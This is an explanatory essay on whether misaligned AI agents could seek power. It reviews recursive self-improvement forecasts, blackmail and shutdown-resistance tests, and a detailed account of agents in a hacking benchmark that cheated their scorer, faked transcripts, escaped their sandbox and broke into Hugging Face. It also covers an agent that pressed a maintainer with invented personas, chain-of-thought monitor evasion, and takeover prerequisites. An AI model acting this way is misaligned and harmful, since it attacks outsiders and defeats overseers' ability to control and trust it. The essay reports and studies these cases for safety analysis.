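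Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and a persistent critic of the AI companies, objects that a model can succeed on a benchmark without being reliable. The GPT-5 figures support him. Its time horizon is about two hours at a 50 per cent success rate, but only about half an hour at 80 per cent. METR replies that the 80 per cent horizon has grown at nearly the same rate as the 50 per cent one, and it expects the same at higher levels. That is a reasonable guess, but METR hasn't measured a 99 per cent horizon, which would need many more tasks, all of them very short.

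How reliable an agent must be also depends on the work. A payroll agent that fails one month in five is useless. An agent that proposes faster ways to train a model can be wrong nine times in ten and still be valuable, provided someone can test each proposal without much time or computing power. Marcus's objection is therefore strong against the claim that agents can already replace most employees, but weaker against the claim that they can speed up AI research.

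Research also requires judgement about which results are worth having, and the evidence that agents have this judgement is weaker. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A further run on one of the papers with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had much the same result. Two papers are a small sample, and both models already have successors, but this is one of the few tests in which the judges knew the question thoroughly and had no stake in the agent's success.

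Agents do better on other tests. An automated system has written a paper that passed peer review at a workshop, where standards can be somewhat lower than at the main conference. Favaro and Clark compared Claude's choices of the next step in a research project with those of human researchers. Mythos Preview's choices were better 64 per cent of the time, up from 50 per cent for 2025 models. However, Anthropic ran that comparison on its own model, and choosing the next step is easier than deciding from scratch what to study for a year.

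### When self-improvement would sustain itself

An agent that can do AI research matters more to the argument than one that can buy timber, because it could set off recursive self-improvement. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop in which better algorithms let a developer train a more capable model on the same computers, which can then help find better algorithms. The paper calls the acceleration self-sustaining if AI progress keeps speeding up without growth in human researchers, computing power or other outside inputs. Automating all of the research would not guarantee this, because the difficulty of finding improvements could grow faster than the models' ability to find them.

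*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) expresses a similar condition as a reproduction number, much like the one used for epidemics. The effects of each improvement compound from one generation of models to the next if the number is above 1, and die away if it is below 1. Even below 1, progress may still be fast for other reasons, such as new data centres.

Cunningham and colleagues multiply three quantities, and the loop sustains itself if the product exceeds 1:

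return to research × extra research effort from more capable AI × extra capability from better algorithms > 1

They estimate the return to research at about 1, because the efficiency of algorithms and the effort spent on improving them have both roughly tripled each year. They put the extra capability from better algorithms at about 6.5. Each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks in one score, would then have to raise research productivity by more than 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15 per cent.

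The best available estimate is that each point adds about 9 per cent to productivity. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when studies had not shown conclusively that AI helped engineers. By spring 2026, Anthropic's staff were estimating that Claude made them four times as productive. If that whole gain came over those 16 points, each point added about 9 per cent, since 1.09 to the power of 16 is about 4. Passing the threshold would have required a more than ninefold gain over the same 16 points.

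Cunningham and colleagues call this a rough calculation. They think the fourfold estimate is very likely too high, in which case the loop is weaker than calculated. But 9 per cent is an average over a period that began with almost no gain, so the most recent points have probably added more than the early ones. The return to research may also have changed. OpenAI said in July that the share of its research computing devoted to running coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months. If effort is now growing that much faster than results, the return has fallen below 1 and the threshold has risen.

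The loop could also stall after a while. Suppose that training a model involves two processes that each use half of the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if that process came to need no computing power at all, training would be only twice as efficient. Shortages of computing power for experiments or of good data could have a similar effect. Cunningham and colleagues think acceleration is more likely at first in narrow fields where a computer can check the answer. In late November, thezvi reported in *AI #196* that Claude and Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem in mathematics, in a form that software can verify. The proof is astonishing if it stands, but it is also the kind of work in which agents should advance first.

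### How much research AI already leads

Anthropic publishes a more direct indicator, the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads", meaning it does the work with only high-level human supervision. The share rose from 1 per cent in March 2026 to 26 per cent in August, according to the company's September post on measuring the pace of AI development.

Anthropic acknowledges that it used its own models to rate the work. A model might overrate what another Claude contributed, and a newer model might rate the same work differently from an older one, so some of the rise could come from the raters. The company could reduce this doubt by letting outsiders re-rate a sample from both months. Even perfect ratings wouldn't show how important the work was, because the quarter of tasks that Claude leads may be the easiest. The rise from almost nothing to 26 per cent is too large to dismiss,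 but it doesn't mean that research is 26 per cent faster.

That month, 22 researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic, took the possibility further in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). They define an intelligence explosion as AI compressing years of its own progress into months or less. They calculate that OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write, in a day. A model uses about 500,000 tokens on a task that would take a researcher a working day, so OpenAI's daily output would match the work of 20 million researchers, with a tenfold error either way. The estimate depends on the models being as good as expert researchers and costing no more to run than today's, which is disputed.

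To judge whether so many researchers would run out of easy discoveries, Chan and colleagues use a number, r, that compares the growth of the automated workforce with the rising difficulty of new ideas. If r is above 1, progress accelerates. Earlier studies of three areas of AI research gave central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9. At those values, progress would become ten times faster than it is today within about a year and a half of full automation.

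The weak point in the argument is the estimate of r. In two of the three areas, the 90 per cent range includes values below 1, at which progress would fade. The data also come from years when computing power was growing very quickly, so some of the progress credited to better software may have come from more chips. But most estimates leave out improvements made after the first stage of training, and including them could raise r. Chan and colleagues call the evidence preliminary and sometimes mixed. Citing Cunningham and colleagues, they accept that the productivity gains have not yet reached the threshold, but they expect newer systems to be close to it.

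The writer Ramez Naam doubts that any of this is visible. In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (2026), he reads the results on OpenAI's real research tasks as flat. Chan and colleagues partly agree, since they describe recent progress as rapid but largely steady. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* offers a possible answer to Naam by arguing that a self-improvement loop can pass the critical point before anyone sees an acceleration. That may be true, but it isn't evidence that the point has been passed. Measuring how much each new model adds to research would settle the matter, but only the companies have the data.

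Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, makes a more basic objection, that large language models are "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence, according to Alliancy's *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (2026). The premise could still hold if he is right, because Carlsmith's agents need to excel at some powerful kinds of work, such as hacking or persuasion, but don't need humanlike minds. Language models that are good at research might also help find whatever method replaces them. LeCun's view does count against the claim that today's models are a few improvements away from superintelligence.

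### Fast and slow forecasts

Forecasts of the time horizon depend heavily on how fast it is assumed to double. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that it had doubled about every seven months since 2019, while Chan and colleagues cite a doubling about every three months since 2024. From 16 hours in March 2026, the horizon would reach about six working weeks by mid-2028 at the slower rate and more than four working years at the faster one. Chan and colleagues say only that some tentative extrapolations point to agents completing months-long research projects by then.

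The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, prefers to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026), Kokotajlo estimates that AI makes them twice as fast, that the gain above normal speed doubles every five months, and that full automation of coding corresponds to a 20-fold speed-up. The gain must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of spring 2028. But he treats a present speed-up of 1.04 times as a rough lower bound, and starting from that figure, the same calculation would give spring 2030. The other forecasts in the update also assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, with no government or company slowing it down.

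*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports far later dates. The median forecast for artificial general intelligence was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, who have unusually accurate forecasting records. Both dates assume that artificial general intelligence arrives before 2100.

Much of the gap comes from the definitions. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines its first milestone, an "Automated Coder", as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software. The institute asked about an AI that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. A company could reach the first milestone with an AI that was still mediocre at other work, such as divorce law.

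Definitions explain only part of the difference. The AI Futures Project also forecasts an AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, and expects it much sooner than 2047. The two groups disagree about how quickly automated coding would lead to competence at everything else, the step from narrow to broad ability that Cunningham and colleagues find uncertain. The institute itself has said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

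Forecasts also go out of date quickly. In December 2025, AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full coding automation three to five years later than the group's previous model had. News outlets reported the change, including HotNews.ro, which ran a January headline that the expert, Kokotajlo, had changed his mind (*Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră*, 2026). By April he had moved his median earlier again, from late 2029 to mid-2028. The group's November update, listed among the references of *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), is titled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". Someone who quoted the January headline in a December debate would be attributing to Kokotajlo a view he no longer held.

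Claims about what AI cannot do can also go out of date within months. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar game-like environments that people can solve without instructions. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, the best frontier model scored about 0.5 per cent. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent under the foundation's standard conditions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* quotes Greg Kamradt of the foundation calling it "a meaningful step change". Progress on one test doesn't show that AI will overcome every other limit, but a critic who cites a failure should name the model and the month it was tested.

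The November forecasts followed a METR report from inside Anthropic. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi says that many people shortened their timelines after reading the report, including Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher. thezvi complains that the companies had been saying much the same for months. He puts the chance of an AI that fully automates AI research in 2027 somewhat below 50 per cent. He thinks plans that need more time than that are bad, and so are plans that would collapse if no such AI arrived in 2027.

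## Do AI agents pursue aims nobody gave them?

Carlsmith's third and fourth premises are that some of the agents people deploy will be misaligned, and that some of those will seek power and resist correction. When he wrote in 2021, the known cases of misalignment came mostly from simple programs, such as ones that played games. By the end of 2026 there was much more evidence. AI agents had broken into a company that nobody had asked them to attack, and outside investigators had read what the agents wrote to themselves during the break-in. It is now fairly clear what the agents did, but people still disagree about why they did it.

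### How training can reward cheating

Developers first train a language model to predict text, then improve it with reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, a program or another model scores the attempt, and training makes whatever earned a high score more likely. Developers want good work, but training reinforces anything that scores well, including cheating. Researchers call such cheating reward hacking.

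OpenAI found a clear example when it reviewed its training runs in the summer of 2026. It had asked an agent to recreate a software library without seeing the original. The agent could send inputs to a hidden copy of the library and check whether its own version gave the same outputs. The agent found a fault in the set-up, got access to the hidden copy and submitted it instead of rebuilding the library. The copy matched perfectly, so the agent received its reward and training made the trick more likely.

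Training can quickly make cheating an agent's main behaviour. Suppose an agent tries to do a task honestly in half of its attempts and tries to copy the answer in the other half. Honest attempts succeed one time in ten, and copying succeeds nine times in ten. Out of 100 attempts, five honest ones and 45 dishonest ones earn the reward, so nine-tenths of the behaviour that training strengthens is copying. The imbalance grows as tasks get harder, and if a task is impossible to do honestly, training can reward only cheating.

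Some tasks in very large training runs are impossible by mistake. In one such task, OpenAI told an agent to publish a post showing a particular time on a mock social media site that had no way to set the time. The agent took control of the computer it was running on, changed the time and earned the reward. OpenAI found that agents probed out-of-bounds systems in this way more often over the course of a training run that contributed to the model behind the July attack. Cheating in general also became more common, though most of it was mundane, such as finding an answer on a public website. Users often want an agent to find a shortcut, which OpenAI says makes the boundary hard to draw.

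An agent that games its score hasn't necessarily acquired an unintended aim. It may have learned a trick that works in one exercise, or it may have learned to get the score by any available means. Only the more general habit would carry over to new situations, and researchers look for it by putting models in situations where they could gain by misbehaving.

### Blackmail and shutdown tests on older models

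The best-known of these experiments is Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), which tested 16 models from several developers. In one scenario, the model ran a fictional company's email account. The emails showed that an executive was having an affair and planned to replace the model that afternoon. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed him in 96 per cent of runs, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did so in 80 per cent. Explicit instructions against such behaviour reduced it but didn't eliminate it.

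The researchers had deliberately left the models few other ways to avoid replacement, so the figures describe what the models did under that constraint. Anthropic knew of no comparable case in ordinary use. The models also sometimes wrote that the situation looked artificial. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in about 55 per cent of the runs in which it wrote that the situation was real, but in under 7 per cent of those in which it wrote that it was in a test.

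Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. It can make a model look safer or more dangerous than it is. A model may behave well because it recognises a test, or badly because it takes the scenario for fiction and plays the villain. Anthropic's figures suggest that good behaviour in a test deserves more suspicion than bad behaviour, but they come from one model in one scenario, and what a model writes about its situation may not be what drives its choice.

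Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, tested resistance to shutdown more directly. In *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models* (2025), it gave models simple maths problems and warned them partway through that the computer would shut down if they asked for the next problem. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown in 79 runs out of 100. When the instructions also told the model to allow the shutdown, it still sabotaged it in seven runs out of 100.

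Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind offered a more mundane explanation for the resistance to shutdown in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025). The models had conflicting instructions to finish the problems and to let the computer shut down. When the researchers stated plainly that the shutdown took priority, the resistance disappeared in both o3 and Google's own model. This is good evidence against a strong drive to survive in those models. It is less reassuring about agents whose instructions conflict by accident, as instructions at work often do.

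All these figures describe models from 2025 and shouldn't be applied to current ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released that September, almost never resorted to blackmail in similar tests, but it often said it was probably being tested. The same problem affects OpenAI's newest model. On 9 September 2026, six days after publishing its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a warning that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable in every setting. It told readers to weigh the good results against the remaining failures, the model's awareness of tests and the limits of monitoring. The most informative evidence from 2026 therefore comes from tests that went wrong and affected real companies.

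### What OpenAI asked the agents to do

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, using a set of 898 tasks called ExploitGym. In each task, an agent receives software with a known weakness and has to use that weakness to retrieve a hidden piece of data called a flag. The agent's instructions included the rule that it had to use the specified weakness and would fail if it got the flag another way.

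OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and intended to keep each one in a sandbox, an environment cut off from the other agents and the internet. It had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking to measure the models' full abilities. Most of the agents that later caused trouble ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. About 5 per cent ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public could already use in a more restricted form.

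ExploitGym estimates that 30 to 40 per cent of the target programs can't be broken into through the specified weakness, which makes those tasks impossible. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. These unsolved tasks made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that the agents later discussed with one another.

### From a request for help to an attack

On 8 July an agent concluded that its task could not be done and left a request for help on an internal server the agents shared. Other agents found the note and answered it. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that by 13 July about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, and Ryan Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, a group that studies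 how to control misaligned AI. OpenAI let them examine the messages and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and chains of thought (the reasoning an agent writes out before acting).

Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. They could have passed by submitting it, because OpenAI checked only the flag. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and wrongly inferred that a second check would search their transcripts for signs of cheating. They spent most of their effort over the next few days trying to fool this nonexistent check. Some agents tried to replace the target programs with easier ones, and others tried to learn how the scoring worked. Agents also found ways to fake entries in their own transcripts. About 7 per cent of the transcripts contain such entries, though all those the investigators found were small, obvious trials.

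The agents divided this work among themselves. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments, and others recruited agents near the end of their runs for experiments that would probably ruin the recruits' own results. One recruit that agreed wrote that its prospects were perhaps already near zero, so the sacrifice was rational.

The agents turned to Hugging Face because it hosts many datasets from AI tests, which might include records of earlier ExploitGym runs or details of the scorer. They obtained working login details for user accounts on 10 July and were running commands on the company's servers the next day. About 700 agents took part, including more than 90 per cent of the 533 that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack.

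Wijk and colleagues had an AI system classify the reasons given by 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour. It found that 97 were interested in the scorer, 89 in solutions or records of earlier attempts, and 66 more broadly in credentials or shared computers, while 21 mentioned helping their peers. Most agents gave several reasons. The investigators had no time to check these classifications carefully, so the broad pattern is more reliable than the exact numbers.

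The agents' interest in credentials and computers fits Bostrom's prediction that agents with widely different goals will seek resources. They were ready to end their own runs but protected the group's chance of passing the test. This doesn't fit the popular picture of an AI that tries to keep itself running, but Bostrom had allowed for it, since software with many copies has little reason to protect any one of them.

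### What the agents knew

In July, Fortune (2026) said that the AI was just completing a task and didn't know it was hacking. Transcripts that Wijk and colleagues published a month later contradict the claim that it didn't know. Agents often wrote that the attack was outside their task. One noted that the user had authorised only the target server, and another wrote: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

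A few agents held back. One called the attack malicious and refused to take part. Another vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access to a dataset because it would be social engineering, or tricking a person into helping. But such concerns rarely changed what the agents did. In about 1,300 transcripts, the investigators found between three and six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none in which it tried.

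The agents were much more interested in deceiving the automated scorer than in deceiving people. At least a fifth expressed a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts, and their written reasons concerned the scorer. The investigators found only weak signs that agents were trying to avoid human detection, such as innocent-looking descriptions on malicious files sent to Hugging Face. An AI plotting against its developers would presumably care a great deal whether they were watching.

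The investigation had limits that matter here. It lasted six days, and OpenAI chose the dates it covered and could remove non-public information from the report. METR accepted free use of OpenAI's models but no payment. The transcripts were so long that the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, to read most of them. The investigators found that the model often adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was reading about, and they couldn't rule out that it had misled them.

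### How people found out and what damage followed

Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did. It disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it and reported it to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Hugging Face had to reconstruct more than 17,000 recorded events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the day after the disclosure, but only as a customer worried about its own data.

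On 19 July an alarm went off at OpenAI because agents were by then breaking into the company's own research systems. The next day its staff found Hugging Face credentials in files the agents had stored, and Hugging Face recognised two of the credentials from its own investigation. OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July and shut down the research model four days later.

The agents had run code on 41 of Hugging Face's data-processing workers, gained administrator-level access to part of its systems, and taken four private code repositories and some private data. OpenAI reports no effect on its customers' data. The damage was slight compared with the catastrophe in Carlsmith's argument, and people stopped the agents permanently once they understood what was happening. But many agents had already stopped on 12 July, probably because some unrelated process ended their runs, and OpenAI noticed nothing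 for another week.

OpenAI had earlier chances to intervene. Agents were leaving one another notes during training in May, and an internal team saw some of this activity. On 27 June a security tool raised an alarm. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym run but saw no need to stop the run. In early July the agents sent so much traffic to the shared server that it failed. OpenAI then discovered that agents had taken administrator control of the server. The company made repairs and restarted the tests on 7 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) stresses these missed signals. The July incident therefore also tested the people in charge, and they did poorly.

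### Other agents that attacked real targets

According to METR, Anthropic reported similar failures, in which its own agents had escaped from sandboxes to cheat on tasks. METR had itself documented dozens more incidents across the major AI companies. The Decoder, a news site about AI, described both sets of cases in the summer of 2026.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, then found the same problem in its own work. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a hacking exercise on simulated networks, using seven models. AISI had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' filters against hacking. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations.

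In the worst case, which involved Mythos 5, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project, then invented several people and used them to press the maintainer to accept it. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. The maintainer refused the code. AISI discovered the activity on 28 July, through a general security alarm, and stopped all the runs within an hour. It found no resulting harm, but said that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

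CyberScoop's *AISI, OpenAI report more ‘unsanctioned’ model hacks* reports that a private security tester also disclosed AI models attacking real systems on the internet. The Hugging Face attack and AISI's cases show that models from at least two developers will attack outsiders under conditions that professional testers considered normal. They happened in security tests with safeguards removed, so they don't show how often agents misbehave in ordinary office work.

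AISI has since moved to simulations, where an attack can't hurt anyone. In late September it announced that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. A supply-chain attack plants malicious code in software that other people will install. If AISI counted only completed attacks, part of the difference may be because GPT-6 Astra is more skilled, not more willing to attack, since a weaker model that tried just as often would complete fewer.

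### Why the agents did it

The agents were misaligned by Carlsmith's definition, because they competently did something that nobody intended. OpenAI also describes their actions as misaligned with the goals of the tasks it had set. It is harder to say whether they had acquired lasting aims of their own, and at least three other explanations are possible.

The agents may have been pursuing a score. This fits most of what they wrote, and it fits the fact that the trouble was concentrated among impossible tasks. OpenAI also found that agents were more likely to join the message board the longer they were allowed to work. But an agent pursuing only its own score would not have spent its remaining time helping other agents with theirs. OpenAI had trained its models to cooperate through an official tool, and it thinks the habit spread to settings without the tool. If so, the agents had learned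 at least two tendencies, to pursue a score and to cooperate, and nobody had meant either to work in this way.

Another possibility is that the agents were playing a part. Language models learn from text that includes hackers' forums and stories about machines that band together. The agents in the July attack wrote about "the collective", and one asked another to accept "permadeath", a word from video games. AISI's agents had been told to act as security experts in a capture-the-flag exercise, as OpenAI notes in its account of that incident. AISI could not establish when its agents understood that they were dealing with real people. Role-play is a less convincing explanation for the July attack, because agents distinguished the server they were allowed to attack from Hugging Face and carried on anyway.

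Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, blames the set-up. He found it "entirely unsurprising" that AISI's agents attacked real targets once they had open internet access and no hacking filters. The July incident supports the same view, since OpenAI's tasks were broken and alarms were ignored. But careless engineering only explains why the agents were able to do harm, not why they tried, since a more obedient agent in the same sandbox would have reported that its task was impossible.

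AISI's figures allow a comparison between models, because the models it tested worked under much the same conditions. GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved in one of its 35 runs, and Mythos 5 in nine of 43. The comparison is rough because some later agents reused accounts that an earlier one had left behind, so the runs were not independent. AISI also found that mistakes in the instructions had made some agents believe the exercise was impossible. But the set-up can't be the whole explanation, because agents sometimes attacked outsiders even when they had everything they needed to solve the exercise properly.

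Better experiments could separate the explanations:

| Explanation | What to change | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Lasting aims of their own | Give agents solvable tasks and no score, but leave a way to gain extra access | They take the access anyway |
| Pursuit of a score | Make cheating useless and tell the agents so | The attacks stop |
| Role-play | Give agents convincing evidence that the targets are real | The attacks stop |
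| Careless engineering | Repair the tasks and restore ordinary safeguards | No model attacks outsiders |

Researchers would also need to study how the behaviour arose in training. Wijk and colleagues had no mandate to do that, and they couldn't query the research model, which OpenAI had locked away. The Decoder reports that METR wants companies to log such incidents and have someone, ideally independent researchers, investigate the motives behind the most serious ones.

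The motive made no difference to Hugging Face, because an attack takes as much work to clean up whether the agent was chasing a score or wanted power. The motive matters more for predicting what stronger agents will do. If the cause is a bad set-up, better sandboxes and working tasks should remove most of the danger. An agent playing a role might stop when someone makes the stakes clear. An agent with lasting aims might behave well only while it had to, as Bostrom warned.

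Score-seeking falls in between. An agent that only wants to pass today's test has no obvious use for permanent power over humanity, and in July several agents gave up their runs without resisting. But such an agent has a reason to control whatever determines its score, and the July agents spent days trying to do that. If people determine the score, a capable enough agent would have a reason to control the people. Carlsmith's argument is therefore about as strong if the unintended aim is a score. It is weaker if the agent stops caring when its task ends, but the July agents' concern for one another's results suggests that we can't depend on this limit.

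### How far misalignment can be reduced

OpenAI has evidence that simple measures help. After the incident, it built a test of how often agents attack systems outside their task during ExploitGym. In preliminary experiments, the rate fell more than a hundredfold when OpenAI added the instructions and software that surround its models in its products. A second model that reviews risky actions before they happen would have flagged most of the dangerous ones. The large effect of an instruction counts against the idea that the agents were determined to attack, because an agent with a strong aim of its own would be harder to dissuade.

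Even so, a hundredfold reduction may not be enough for a company that runs so many agents. If 5 per cent of 20,000 agents would attack outside systems, a hundredfold reduction would still leave ten, and in July one agent's note was enough to start the message board. OpenAI also measured the improvement with its own test, which it designed after it knew what had gone wrong.

Training can help too. OpenAI says it has patched the vast majority of the reward hacks it has seen, and reports that Astra broke security and safety rules less often in its alignment tests than GPT-5.6 Sol did. Both this result and AISI's seemingly conflicting simulations could be correct, because a model can break fewer rules on average and still carry out more of one serious kind of attack. The average is less useful than the rate of serious attacks to someone deciding whether to trust an agent with a power grid.

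Developers also watch for misbehaviour by reading a model's chain of thought. Nearly everything known about the July agents' motives comes from their chains of thought. Agents wrote openly about faking their transcripts, even though they believed a checker would read those transcripts. Wijk and colleagues aren't sure why. One possibility they mention is that OpenAI tries not to score models on their written reasoning, so training gives them little reason to disguise it.

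That candour may not last. *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (Campus Technology, 2026) reports that Astra has become better at controlling what appears in its chain of thought, and that OpenAI concludes models of its class could evade the systems that monitor their reasoning. Most of the evidence so far comes from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring. The company has seen no sign of hidden messages inside ordinary-looking reasoning, and thinks the problem may be largely confined to tasks that need little reasoning. But if a later model learned to keep its plans out of its chain of thought without being told to, investigators of the next incident could have a complete record of what the agents did but no reliable account of why.

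## Could misaligned agents take control that people cannot take back?

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 without anyone asking them to, but people stopped them. Carlsmith's fifth premise requires agents that people can't stop. To take control for good, agents would need copies of themselves that survived a shutdown, and the money and computing power to keep those copies running. They would need influence over people, who still run the mines, power stations and armies. They would also need a means of harm that could disable governments or frighten them into giving way. And they would have to outlast the human response, which could go on for years after the first surprise. Agents that met only some of these conditions could cause a disaster, but people could recover from it and take back control.

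Researchers have tested these abilities separately. They know a good deal about how well agents can hack, something about their skill at persuasion and laboratory work, and almost nothing about how long they could hold out against people determined to remove them.

### Breaking into computer networks

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, in three of ten attempts. A later version finished it in six of ten, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. The network was small and weakly defended, and nobody was watching it for intruders.

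AISI then spent five months on a harder network called Zero Energy, which imitates a company doing commercially sensitive research. It had stronger defences, and AISI did not deliberately leave a way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models took over the network in every completed run without human help. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 completed runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 (Mathur, *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*). GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The two newer models formed hypotheses about the defences, ran experiments and built their own tools, behaviour AISI had not seen on its earlier networks.

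The attacks were also cheap. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports just over five hours, evidently for a single run.

AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, and no security team, human or AI, was there to respond. The computers lacked recent security updates. A mistake in the set-up also let the models reach internal systems that they should have had to break into first. The Jakarta Post quotes AISI calling the results "a floor, not a ceiling". That reasonably describes the models' skill, since a bigger budget or better software could improve their results. But a real attack could do worse, because a real company may have people watching.

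Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre makes the same distinction in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. He says the test doesn't prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, or that a model could evade a capable security team. But he thinks the simulated network may have been more secure than many real ones.

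Avoiding detection matters more to a takeover than breaking into systems, because agents would have to stay in place after people started looking for them. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026) found that Astra could consistently find and exploit serious weaknesses in a range of targets, though it had no success against fully hardened ones. Astra was far better at breaking in than the older GPT-5.6 Sol but about the same at evasion, scoring 52 per cent to Sol's 51 per cent.

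### Copies that survive a shutdown

An agent that breaks into a company's server usually keeps running on computers elsewhere. The July agents ran commands on Hugging Face's machines, but the model choosing those commands ran on OpenAI's computers, and OpenAI could shut it down. To keep running after a shutdown, an agent would need a copy of the model, which is a very large file of numbers, and powerful chips to run it on. It would also need someone to pay for the electricity, or a way to use it without the owner noticing.

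AISI has tested some of the skills an agent would need to copy itself without help, such as obtaining computing power and setting up a working copy. By 2025 the best models could do more than half of these tasks in simplified conditions, though the institute thought a real attempt would probably fail. Those results are old, and the models that solved Zero Energy would presumably do better. But passing the tasks one at a time is easier than doing them all in sequence while a developer tries to stop the agent.

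Open-weight models make a shutdown much harder because anyone can download and run them, and a developer can't recall copies from thousands of people's machines. In 2025 open-weight models were six to ten months behind the frontier in AISI's hacking tests. AISI later found a smaller gap, but warned that this didn't show open-weight models would match the jump made by Mythos Preview. British officials now think open-weight models could have hacking abilities like Astra's in 2027, according to Fakti's *OpenAI model solves Britain's toughest cyber test*. If the officials are right, agents could run copies of such a model outside its developer's control without having to steal it. The police could still seize the computers running those copies, but they would have to find each one first.

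### Influence over people

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at Oxford University and AISI, compared AI with skilled human persuaders. Online participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a person, and then rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, and each spent about eight paid hours preparing. They moved opinion 8.3 points more than an unrelated chat did, and the AI moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

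In a separate experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Professional fundraisers increased the average gift by about 7p, and Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by about 21p.

The AI seems to have won by writing more, and faster. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted how persuasive it was better than the number of accurate claims did, and people largely couldn't tell which claims were false. This is worrying for elections, but it doesn't suggest that AI can make people believe anything at all.

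The AI's effect on people's opinions also faded, falling from 12.9 points to 1.9 when Hackenburg and colleagues followed up five to ten months later. Agents that needed a nation's support for years would have to keep persuading people, but an agent that needed an employee to approve one payment would only have to be convincing for a few minutes.

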